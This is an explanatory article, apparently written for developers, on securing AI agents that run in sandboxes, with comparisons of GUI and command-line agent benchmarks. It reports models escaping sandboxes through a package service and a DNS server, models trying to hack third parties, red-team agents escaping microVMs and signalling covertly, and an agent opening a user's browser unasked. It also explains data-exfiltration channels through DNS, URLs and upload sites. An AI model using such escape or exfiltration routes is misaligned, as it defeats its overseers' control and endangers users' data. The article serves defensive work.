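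Codex can work on a locked Mac if the user enables this. It unlocks the computer briefly, covers every screen and locks it again if anyone touches the keyboard or mouse. These measures protect against a passer-by but don't limit what a hijacked Codex could do in the applications it is already allowed to use.

An agent can enter invoices more safely if the accounting program is on a separate virtual desktop. A hijacked agent could still damage the accounts, but it couldn't open the owner's private e-mail or photographs. Letting the agent use the owner's own desktop is easier to start with because everything is already installed and signed in, but a mistake there can do more harm for the same reason.

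### The precautions and their reasons

The first of Anthropic's four precautions for developers is to use a dedicated virtual machine or container with few privileges, which protects the host from attacks and accidents. OpenAI also recommends an isolated browser or virtual machine. Users who let an agent work on their own desktop can't follow this advice, so they depend more on the other precautions.

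The second is to keep sensitive data away from the agent, especially login details, because an agent can't leak a password it doesn't have. If a task needs a login, Anthropic suggests a separate account with few privileges. For the invoice, this could be an account that can enter bills but not pay them.

Anthropic also advises developers to limit internet access to an allowlist of websites. The agent is then less likely to encounter hostile text and has fewer places to send stolen data. OpenAI wants developers to restrict the permitted actions as well.

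The fourth precaution is to ask a person before any action with serious consequences, such as making a payment or accepting a contract. These actions are hard to reverse, and some need the consent of the person they bind. The check has to come before each action, because Claude can send a whole sequence at once and might finish a purchase before the next screenshot. OpenAI counts typing private information into a form as sending it, and a web page can in fact transmit each letter as it is typed, before anyone clicks "Submit".

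As with shell commands, people may approve these requests without reading them, so developers should save confirmation for the few actions that matter and state clearly what each one will do. "Pay £1,830 to this supplier?" is much easier to judge than a request to click at certain coordinates.

OpenAI adds that text on the screen can never give the agent permission. A web page might claim that the user has already approved a transfer, but only the user can approve it. Telling the model this helps, but it may disobey, so OpenAI tells developers to enforce the same rules in their own software. Anthropic's screenshot classifiers add another layer of protection, but they can also fail.

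Finally, OpenAI recommends limits on steps, time or cost, a way for the user to stop the agent, and a check of the actual result. The limits stop a stuck agent, and the check is necessary because an agent can report success after a click that missed. In OpenAI's parcel example, the developer's code checks the page itself to confirm that the pickup details are open before it accepts the agent's answer. An equivalent check for the invoice would open the saved record and compare the amount with the original.

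## What is let through the boundary: network access, passwords and files

A strong isolation layer makes it hard for an agent to break out of its sandbox, but it has no effect on the connections, passwords and files that a developer gives the agent on purpose. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped in two incidents disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models got out through a package service, which was the only network access the company had allowed them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a test environment the company thought was closed had a connection to the internet.

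### Four levels of network access

Engineers call traffic that leaves a sandbox *egress*. A developer can block it completely, allow only requests for software packages from an internal server, allow only a list of destinations, or allow everything. The table shows how each setting would affect the agent that repairs a JavaScript calendar program.

| Step in the repair | No access | Package mirror | Allowlist with GitHub and the package registry | Open access |
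|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests with libraries already there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install another library | No | Yes, if the mirror has it | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the program from GitHub | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the fix for review | No | No | Yes, with a login | Yes, with a login |
| Look up an unfamiliar error on any website | No | No | No | Yes |

Without network access, the agent can use only what somebody put in the sandbox beforehand. That is enough for many jobs, including most analysis of uploaded files. As with a closed code interpreter, a hijacked agent can leak data only through its other tools.

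A sandbox that contains the agent's own software needs a network connection to the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allows only this connection, to the model's API, by default in cybersecurity tests and keeps the API keys outside the sandbox. Anthropic also wants testers to verify the configuration before every test, because a connection they think is off may be on. It wants them to give the model a rule, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that there is no internet. If that statement is wrong, a model that believes it may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

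A *package mirror* is a server inside an organisation that holds copies of software packages. When the agent runs *npm install*, the request goes to the mirror instead of the public registry. Novita AI's *Why Agent-Driven Package Installs Are a Supply Chain Risk* explains that a mirror can offer only approved versions and can check each one's *hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A person must approve any package the project doesn't already use. A matching hash proves only that the package is the one that person approved, so if they missed malicious code in it, every agent that installs the package gets that code too.

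Some package servers fetch a missing package from the public registry when an agent asks for it. Nobody has to stock such a server in advance, but it needs its own internet connection. OpenAI's July test used this kind of server. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that an agent that takes over a permitted service can contact whatever that service can contact. Developers usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it, but GitLab argues that they should also ask what else the service can contact.

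GitLab's advice for package servers follows from this. The server should be able to reach only the registries it serves, and agents should be able to use only its download functions, because they don't need the administrative ones. Normal traffic to such a server varies little, with short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, so operators can set alarms for connections that stay open or for large outbound transfers. GitLab also recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet.

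An allowlist lets the agent contact only a few outside destinations. A common way to enforce the list is an *egress proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that receives every outgoing request and forwards only those to permitted destinations. Xu and colleagues describe an egress proxy for OpenAI's hosted containers that also lets the operator see the traffic.

A program may ignore its proxy setting and try to connect directly, so the proxy helps only if direct connections are blocked. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* recommends firewall rules that drop all traffic to addresses outside the permitted ranges. An attacker who exploits an unknown flaw elsewhere in the system can then send data only to the permitted addresses.

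Each of those addresses can receive data and return hostile text. OpenAI tells developers to treat anything the agent fetches as potentially hostile. It also recommends logging which sites the agent requested and which it reached, and reviewing the logs periodically.

Open network access lets an agent do work that nobody can plan for, such as searching forums for an unfamiliar error or trying out a program against a live service. It also lets a hijacked agent send data anywhere, and it puts other people's systems at risk as well as the user's data. UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access in some of its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. The Claude model involved was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the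 result doesn't apply directly to released products.

### How permitted channels carry data out

A program can sometimes send data out of a sandbox by looking up a website's name, even if the sandbox blocks the connection to the site. To find the site's numerical address, the program asks a *DNS server*. If that server doesn't know the answer, it passes the query to a server that the domain's owner controls. The query contains the full name, and a program can put almost any short text in front of the domain, so the owner can read small pieces of data from the queries alone. The operator can prevent this by having the proxy look up names, only for permitted domains, and giving the sandbox no other DNS server.

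In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a badly configured DNS server to get online, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026).

Permitted sites are harder to deal with because many accept uploads from anyone. The agent needs GitHub to download the calendar's code, but a hijacked agent could also post private files to a thief's GitHub account. A proxy that checks only domains can't distinguish the download from the theft. OpenAI warns developers to permit only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data, yet its own sample allowlist includes GitHub. Following the warning strictly would rule out much of the work that makes an allowlist useful. A developer can reduce the risk by permitting only certain addresses on a site, or only downloads, but then the proxy has to decrypt and inspect the traffic, and somebody has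 to work out which requests each task needs.

OpenAI also advises caution with sites that pass requests on to other services. For example, a translation site that fetches any page a visitor names would give the agent indirect access to much of the web.

Even an agent that only reads pages can send data, because a web address can contain text. A hostile page might tell the agent to open an address that ends with the user's account number, and the site's owner would then find the number in the server's records. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Deploys Web Index Defense Against AI Agent Data Theft* describes OpenAI's countermeasure, which checks whether an address is already public before an agent opens it. An address invented to carry one person's account number is unlikely to pass. OpenAI acknowledges that the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy and can't prevent every prompt injection.

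### Passwords the agent can use but not read

Many services require a password or an *API key*, a string of characters that identifies who is making a request. The simplest way to give an agent a key is to store it in the sandbox, but a hijacked agent can then read it and send it to someone else. OpenAI's hosted containers let an agent use a key without having the key itself.

Suppose the agent has to fetch exchange rates from a paid service. The developer gives OpenAI the service's domain, the key, and a placeholder for the key, such as *$API_KEY*. The model and the container receive only the placeholder. The model writes a command to request the rates, with *$API_KEY* where the key belongs. As the request leaves, software at the boundary replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only if the destination is the approved domain. If a hijacked agent sent the same request to another permitted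 site, that site would receive only the placeholder.

Since websites normally encrypt their traffic, the software that inserts the key has to decrypt the request. It is a valuable target because it holds the secrets and handles private traffic. A careless service could also reveal the key by repeating the request in its reply. OpenAI promises in its documentation that real keys don't appear in anything the model reads. Its sample code can be used to check this, because it sends a dummy key to a test site that returns the headers it receives.

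The method protects a key from theft, but a hijacked agent can still misuse it. If the key gives full access to a customer database, the agent can ask to delete every record, and the proxy will add the key as usual. The key's permissions therefore still matter. A read-only key is enough for looking up exchange rates.

Placeholders are much harder to use on a desktop that is logged in to a person's accounts. When someone signs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a *session cookie*, a piece of data that the browser sends with later requests to prove who the user is. The cookie is inside the sandbox with the browser, so the agent can keep using the session even if the user typed the password. A proxy could in principle keep the real cookie outside the sandbox and give the browser a placeholder, but a reliable version might need separate work for each site, because many sites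 use several cookies, change them during a session and read them with their own scripts.

A website login tends to give an agent more access than an API key does. A developer may be able to get a key that can only be used to read invoices, while anyone who signs in can usually do everything the account allows. Access to a mailbox is especially risky because many services send password-reset links by e-mail, so an agent that can read the mailbox might get into accounts that nobody meant to give it.

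A personal computer may have dozens of accounts open, and an agent can end up in the user's browser without being asked. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Code a screenshot of an unwanted scroll bar and asking it to find the cause. He came back to the computer a few minutes later and saw Claude open a window in his regular Firefox and go to the faulty part of his program. Later it opened Safari too. He had not told it to control a browser. Claude was only investigating the fault, but the browser it used might well have been signed in to his accounts.

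### Files that cross the boundary

Trusted programs outside a sandbox may later act on files that an agent wrote inside it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) therefore requires stronger isolation in the company's research systems, both for code that models write and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output.

Developers can also limit an agent's access to files. An agent that summarises contracts needs to read them but not change them, so a read-only folder is enough. The agent then can't delete the originals, though it could still leak them through an open network. If the agent has to edit files, it can work on a copy, and a person can review the changes before they replace the originals. The review takes time, and on a large project the reviewer may miss something.

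### Prompt injection in code, browsers and desktops

Giving an agent network access, passwords and files is more dangerous if hostile text can easily take control of the agent. AI companies can measure how easily this happens by giving a model a harmless task, planting malicious instructions in something it will read and counting how often it follows them. The rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker can improve the text after each failure, and whether the released product's safeguards are on. To compare coding, browsing and desktop use fairly, a tester would have to keep these conditions constant and find equally strong attacks for source code, web pages and screenshots.

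Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the document. Anthropic also found that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. These results compare a model with its predecessors, so they don't show whether desktops are more exposed than shells.

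That view is plausible for other reasons. A desktop agent reads whatever is on the screen, including advertisements, notifications and messages that arrive during the task. A filter designed for text won't find instructions inside an image, and any logged-in accounts increase the harm a successful attack can do.

Coding agents, like desktop agents, read a lot of text written by strangers, such as bug reports and the documentation of downloaded packages. An attacker who hijacks a coding agent through such text can use its shell to search thousands of files with one command, which would take a desktop agent far longer by clicking. A coding agent with open network access and several keys in its environment may well be in more danger than a desktop agent that works in one accounting program with no network. The access a developer allows can matter more than whether the agent types commands or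 clicks.

### The dispute over live package access

After OpenAI's July incident, critics questioned whether the agents had needed the package service. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, called the service "entirely unnecessary" in comments to The Stack. In his view, an agent that needs a package should request it from a person or another agent outside the sandbox, who would put it in a read-only location. He also said that high-security tests normally use a *data diode*, a hardware device that lets data through in only one direction.

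OpenHands likewise argues for sandboxes with no outside connection. It acknowledges that somebody then has to keep the internal package registry up to date, along with the imitations of outside services that programs use during tests. It considers this inconvenience worth accepting, given what a capable model might do with outside access.

The case for live access is that programmers seldom know at the start which packages they will need. One library may depend on dozens of others, and an agent may have to try several versions before a program works. If a person has to approve each download, a job that should run overnight could stop in its first few minutes. As a compromise, GitLab recommends keeping the package server but restricting what it can do and reach.

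Keirstead's criticism is strong when somebody can list the packages in advance. In a security test, the tasks are fixed, so the testers can usually install everything before the agent starts, and live access mainly saves preparation. The criticism is weaker for a general coding agent, which may get an unfamiliar project with every request. Codex's cloud version compromises by using a separate setup phase, which works well unless the agent discovers partway through a task that it needs another library.

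Keirstead's alternative also leaves a small channel open. If the helper outside the sandbox is another AI agent, it has internet access and reads messages from the sandboxed agent that could contain hostile instructions. An ordinary program that accepts only a package's name and version would be harder to manipulate.

Testing is another reason to allow internet access. A source told Axios that some sandboxes had it to give testers a realistic picture of what the models could do. But the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. Anthropic now uses closed sandboxes by default for cybersecurity tests but concedes that some may need the internet. For those, it will work with the outside testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned targets.

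### OpenAI takes frontier training offline

OpenAI first responded to the July incident by tightening its network controls. It paused work with its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored a more limited way to run code. In August, it described new controls meant to prevent an attacker from reaching the internet by compromising a single program or supporting service. It also removed shared services that might contain flaws. The work caused considerable expense and delay, and OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

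This did not prevent the DNS incident on 20 September. Constantin reports that OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had removed live internet access from all such training. The models now search and browse a stored copy of the web.

The stored copy supplies web pages the way a mirror supplies packages, so a model can still practise finding and reading information but can't post a message or attack a real site. The pages will gradually go out of date, and they are a poor substitute for a service that responds to what a visitor does. OpenAI also says that complete isolation isn't possible yet, because its tests need some outside connections to run and to let staff monitor them.

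OpenAI used teams of its strongest models to attack the new arrangement. The models tried to get online, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents combined several bugs to escape from microVMs. Others sent signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor, the Linux kernel and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. It also began to monitor the hidden signals.

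These findings suggest that the isolation layer matters even when somebody watches the network, although the July incidents alone could give the opposite impression. A very capable model may attack either the isolation layer or the network. OpenAI said its agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company kept training offline and added ways to stop a model quickly. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. For research jobs in general, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An automatic stop limits the damage after an escape, though a model can do a lot in 35 seconds.

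Anthropic took a similar step on 9 October, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Neither decision means that every customer's agent should work offline. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they pose a greater risk than its released models. Customers' tasks can also require live access. A model can learn to compare flights from stored pages, but an agent booking a seat for tomorrow needs the airline's live site.

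## What the extra power buys: tests on the same tasks

Every extra permission gives a hijacked or mistaken agent another way to do harm, so a developer needs to know how much each permission helps. The best evidence comes from studies that give agents the same tasks in different environments and check the results in the same way. Four studies from 2026 do this. One compares agents that have a shell with agents that have no computer, and the other three compare typed commands with a graphical interface.

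### From plain text to a shell

In January 2026, *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* tested seven models on problems from six fields outside programming. Each model answered once in text alone and once with a Linux container that gave it a shell, a file editor, Python with scientific libraries, and internet access. With the container, it could take up to 100 turns and install any other software.

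The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, first with text alone and then with the container. Programs checked most of the answers, and another language model judged the answers to the physics and long-document questions.

| Field | Problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30 from a US competition, 16 attempts each | 85.6 → 92.2 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 46.0 → 32.5 |
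| Physics | 650 at undergraduate level | 46.7 → 52.5 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 22.9 → 25.6 |
| Chemistry | 450 | 83.3 → 84.4 | 81.1 → 81.6 | 56.4 → 49.3 |
| Biomedicine | 500 | 37.0 → 38.0 | 55.8 → 49.0 | 10.2 → 9.4 |
| Long documents | 100, four attempts each | 60.5 → 61.8 | 66.3 → 66.8 | 8.6 → 10.5 |
| Following exact instructions | 300 | 59.3 → 72.0 | 71.3 → 78.3 | 33.7 → 29.0 |

The container raised 32 of the 36 scores for models other than Qwen3-4B, which is by far the smallest. The paper calls these gains consistent, but some exceptions are large. GPT-5 lost almost 7 points in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2 lost almost 12 at following instructions.

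Qwen3-4B did worse in four of the six fields. It took nearly twice as many turns as the other models but rarely used them to calculate anything or open a file. The researchers then trained it in the container on general reading tasks, with the texts stored as files. Its mathematics score with the container rose from 32.5% to 53.3%, and its average number of turns fell from 23.7 to 7. A shell seems to help only a model that can use it well, but a small model can be trained to do so.

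Because the models had internet access, they could have looked up some of the answers. The researchers reworded the problems to prevent this and read a sample of the runs, so cheating probably doesn't explain most of the gains.

### How much of the gain needs a shell

None of the four studies compares a code interpreter with a shell on the same tasks, but the January study records what the models did in the container, which gives a rough idea of how much a closed Python interpreter could have done.

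In mathematics, the larger models spent 43.4% of their turns on computation, such as solving equations numerically or trying many cases. A code interpreter can do that too, so it alone would probably provide most of the gain. A code interpreter could also handle one of the instruction tasks, which asked for three sentences about medieval history with equal numbers of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a Python program that tried combinations of phrases and found 363 sets that met these requirements.

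The larger models made more use of the open shell's outside access in chemistry, where they spent 18.4% of their turns fetching software or data. In one problem, the model had to determine the properties of compounds given only by name. It installed Java and then OPSIN, a program that works out a molecule's structure from its name, which it couldn't have done in a closed interpreter. But the container improved the chemistry scores of three of the six larger models by only 1.1 points or less, so the extra software often made little difference.

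On long documents, Claude scored only slightly higher with the container and the documents stored as files (61.8%) than with no container (60.5%). When the researchers put the documents in its prompt inside the container, it scored 11.9%, probably because it had too few tokens (word fragments) left to work with. The documents averaged about 100,000 tokens for each question, and the whole run had a limit of 131,072.

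All these problems require the agent to give an answer. A shell has a clearer advantage when the agent has to change something. For example, an agent in a closed interpreter can't repair the calendar program because it can't download the code.

### The same desktop tasks by mouse and by command

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared *GUI agents*, which act through a graphical interface, with *CLI agents*, which act through typed commands. The benchmark has 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including LibreOffice, Chrome and the audio editor Audacity. Both kinds of agent started with the same files and instruction, which described the desired result but not the steps. A program then checked the saved files and settings, and an agent passed a task only if every check succeeded.

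The GUI agents saw screenshots and could click, drag, scroll and type, but they couldn't open a terminal. The CLI agents could use the shell to look around, but they had to make every change through CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for desktop applications, such as one that adds a labelled shape to a diagram. The instructions forbade writing a Python script or editing a file directly, even where that would have been easy. These rules help separate the effect of the interface from that of general programming skill, but they make the CLI agents much less powerful than an ordinary shell agent.

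The best GUI agent, which used GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best CLI agent, which used the stronger GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 48.2%. Three models worked both ways, and for each of them the gap was much wider:

| Model | Passed as a GUI agent | Passed as a CLI agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |

Commands were sometimes better even for work that looks visual. One task was to make a four-page diagram with named pages and labelled shapes. The CLI agents created each item with a command, while the GUI agents ran out of steps with much of the diagram missing. In another task, adding four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, the GUI agents succeeded by using the program's menus. The CLI agents failed because their commands didn't reliably save the labels in the project.

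### What better commands changed

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the ready-made commands were limiting the CLI agents. They had GPT-5.5 compare the commands' code with each check in the scoring programs, and found that the commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. GPT-5.5 then added or repaired commands until tests showed that the commands could satisfy every check. With the extended set, the same model passed 69.3% of the tasks, 10 percentage points more than the best GUI agent.

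| Kind of work | GUI agent (GPT-5.4) | CLI agent (GPT-5.5), original commands | CLI agent (GPT-5.5), extended commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Zoom settings and calls | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
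| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The 69.3% can't be fairly compared with the GUI agent's 59.1%, because GPT-5.5 used the scoring programs to decide which commands were missing, and the same programs then graded the agent. The new commands might be much less complete for other tasks in the same applications. Zhou and colleagues present the result as a diagnosis, not as what a user should expect.

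The original comparison was also uneven, but it put the CLI agents at a disadvantage. An application's developers design its menus to cover what users need, while the CLI agents had a recent collection of commands with large gaps. The results with the extended set show that those gaps caused much of the CLI agents' deficit, but not all of it, since GPT-5.5 still failed three tasks in ten when every check had a suitable command. The declines of about three tasks in documents and two in spreadsheets are too small to mean much.

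The GUI agent got no help based on the scoring programs. In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step directions for 176 tasks, including which menus to open and when to save. It finished about a fifth faster but passed only one more task, raising its pass rate from 59.7% to 60.2%, so knowing the procedure was evidently not its main difficulty.

### When the CLI agent can write its own programs

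In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a CLI agent much more freedom. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, could combine the CLI-Anything commands with any shell command or Python script. Their benchmark, released in May, has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications and later supplied the starting material for *GUI vs. CLI*. For their comparison, they removed applications unsuited to commands, leaving 343 tasks in 14 applications.

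| Agent | Tasks passed | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GUI | 75.2% | 288 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GUI | 73.0% | 622 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, CLI | 67.2% | 141 seconds |

With the same model, the GUI agent passed about 20 more tasks (6 percentage points) but took more than four times as long. Some of that small difference could be due to chance. In *GUI vs. CLI*, the same model passed 24 percentage points more tasks with the GUI. The CLI agent's freedom to write programs probably explains much of why the gap is smaller here, though removing the least suitable applications must have helped it too.

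Both studies score runs more strictly than a look at the screen would. For example, a screenshot can look correct even if the agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. Wei and colleagues had people judge 120 completed runs. Their checking programs agreed with the people on 113 runs, while a language model that studied the screenshots agreed on 95.

### Phones without the screen

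In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Android phones. Their CLI agents saw only text and worked through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that runs commands on a phone from a computer. The GUI agents looked at the phone's screen and tapped, swiped and typed.

On two existing benchmarks, the best CLI agent scored higher than the best GUI agent Gu and colleagues could run. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 71.8% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld and 51.9% of the 117 in MobileWorld. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model trained to operate phones, passed 69.3% and 43.2%. The developers of another GUI model report 77.6% on AndroidWorld, but Gu and colleagues couldn't check this because the evaluation code isn't public.

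They argue that such benchmarks leave out requests that are poorly suited to a touchscreen, so they wrote 45 tasks of that kind. Each agent attempted three versions of every task, with a limit of 50 steps. The table gives the best score in each category.

| Category | Example | Best CLI agent | Best GUI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk changes | Delete all the app installers in Downloads | 76.7% | 56.7% |
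| Filtering | List the expenses above the user's average | 86.7% | 40.0% |
| Totals and rankings | Find this month's three largest kinds of expense | 83.3% | 43.3% |
| Work across apps | Find texts that arrived during yesterday's meetings | 48.1% | 11.1% |
| Hidden device settings | List the apps that can use the phone's location | 55.6% | 16.7% |
| All 45 tasks | | 68.9% | 33.3% |

A database query can filter or add up hundreds of expenses in one command, while a GUI agent has to scroll through them and keep track of what it saw. Comparing a calendar with text messages is hard for a GUI agent for the same reason. Bulk deletion is easier because the agent can keep tapping until everything is gone.

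These results are harder to interpret because the GUI agents used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, while the strongest CLI agents used leading commercial models. Gu and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.7 through the phone's screen, so some of its lead may come from the model rather than the CLI. But model strength can't easily explain the whole gap. A CLI agent using MiniMax M2.7 scored 55–58% on AndroidWorld, well below the best GUI agent, yet passed 66.7% of the 45 special tasks, twice the best GUI score.

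Some tasks still required the screen. The researchers found no command-line solution for 13 AndroidWorld tasks and 16 MobileWorld tasks. These included drawing freehand, taking photographs and copying details from a picture of a receipt.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from who chose the tasks and why. The 45 phone tasks favour commands by design. The desktop tasks were originally made for GUI agents, and although Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions neutrally, the scoring still partly reflected that origin. One task asked the agent to add a sphere to a 3D design and label it "Planet". The design program gives every object an internal name as well as a label, and adding the sphere through the menus automatically sets the internal name to "Sphere". The CLI agent made a suitable object but gave it a different internal name, so it failed all the checks on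 the sphere, even though a person who opened the design might have been satisfied.

The *ready-made commands* matter most when an agent isn't allowed to use anything else. In the phone study, the researchers tested CLI agents with the plain shell alone and with four added tools for reading, writing and finding files and querying databases. The tools raised GPT-5.3 Codex's AndroidWorld scores by 12 to 14 points, partly because the model often made mistakes with quotation marks in long shell commands. They changed the other models' scores by no more than 1.4 points. Most of the models could evidently write the commands they needed, which the CLI agents in *GUI vs. CLI* weren't allowed to do.

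The model can also change the result more than the interface does. In *GUI vs. CLI*, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the CLI agent's pass rate from 24.3% to 48.2% with the same commands and tasks. Comparing a strong model using a shell with a weaker one using a screen is therefore a poor test of the interfaces.

Only the two desktop studies tested the same model both ways, and the GUI agent passed more tasks each time. The studies share several researchers and much of their material, so they provide weaker evidence than two separate studies normally would. The models are also several generations old. For ordinary desktop applications, a screen seems to have improved the results of early 2026 models, but only slightly when the alternative was an unrestricted shell. None of these tasks resembles the repair of a large program, where a shell agent would have a much greater advantage.

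### How the two kinds of agent fail

Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed runs by the best GUI agent and 80 by the best CLI agent with the original commands. They attributed 93.8% of the CLI failures to commands that were missing or didn't work as described. For example, one agent had to relabel four objects in a design made with FreeCAD, a 3D design program. It found the FreeCAD commands, but they required a different file format and stopped with an error, so the agent reported that the task was impossible.

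In other runs, the agent guessed at something the application's window would have shown. One task asked it to change Audacity's default sample format, which sets the precision of recordings. The commands gave no access to that preference, so the agent looked through the settings it could see and changed a similarly named one, leaving the default sample format as it was.

In 61.3% of the GUI failures, the agent carried out the procedure wrongly, for instance by skipping a confirmation or stopping too soon. In the other 38.7%, it couldn't find the right menu or control. These two kinds of failure are hard to separate, since an agent that doesn't know the procedure also doesn't know which menu to look for. Some GUI agents also failed to check their work. One added three labels to a recording, opened the dialog for exporting them, and declared the task finished, although no file had been exported.

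On the phones, GUI and CLI agents both failed most often because they didn't follow the instructions exactly. GUI agents also tended to repeat the same step or give up early. CLI agents more often took actions that didn't match their own reasoning, or checked the result poorly.

Longer tasks reveal other weaknesses. *OSWorld2.0*, which introduced a harder desktop benchmark, found that agents lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. These faults, rather than basic clicking or coding errors, were now the main causes of failure. A better interface would probably do little to fix most of them.

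### OSWorld and Terminal-Bench in autumn 2026

The best-known public benchmarks are OSWorld for desktops and Terminal-Bench for shells. The current versions of both are much harder because models had nearly mastered the earlier ones. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, the best agent had reached 90.2% by August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without running code.

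OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 tasks, but the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, and agents can earn partial credit for passing some of them. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 77.67% but completed only 44.33% of the tasks. The gap can be this large because missing one checkpoint makes a task incomplete. For a company that wants a finished expense report, the completion rate is usually the relevant number.

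The newest results are for OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a model released in November, gives partial scores on the tasks that need no internet connection. The same page has results from Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work in a terminal:

| Model | OSWorld 2.1, partial score | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 74.6% |
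| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 58.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 68.1% |

The 89.3% score doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 finished nine in ten desktop tasks. Comparing it with other published OSWorld 2 scores is also risky. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, warns that the releases differ in their tasks and grading, that some scores cover only the offline tasks, and that Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading when it tested Fable 5.1.

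Terminal-Bench has changed even faster. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, in which every model scored below 65% on 89 tasks. Fable 5 later reached 83.8% on version 2.1. Version 3.0, which replaced it, has 74 harder tasks from a wider range of work, including mathematical proofs, music scores and mechanical parts, and lets agents use the open internet. On this version, the Terminal-Bench team reported scores of 33.8% for Fable 5 and 34.4% for the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

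Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, repaired 19, and gave agents eight hours per task so that slow runs would rarely count as failures. Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) reports Anthropic's own results for this version: 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 42.0% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Fable 5 scored higher than it did on version 3.0, which may be partly due to the longer time limit and the repaired tasks.

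Safety measures can also affect a score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% for the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the model declined some tasks that touched on cybersecurity or biology, and older Claude models attempted them instead. If those tasks count as failures, the score is 79.03%.

These two benchmarks can't show whether an agent works better with a desktop or a shell, because their tasks are neither the same nor equally hard. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the 3-point difference could come from the tasks. In the table above, GPT-6 Astra ranks last of the five models on OSWorld-Verified but second on Terminal-Bench 2.1. That suggests the benchmarks measure partly different abilities, but it doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do OSWorld's tasks through a shell.

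The benchmarks don't strictly separate desktop use from programming either. OSWorld-Verified has a separate category for agents that work only through the screen, because others may run code or read a text description of the windows. A high score from an agent that can run code may result as much from programming as from clicking. Measuring the desktop's contribution would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without it.

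## Speed and expense

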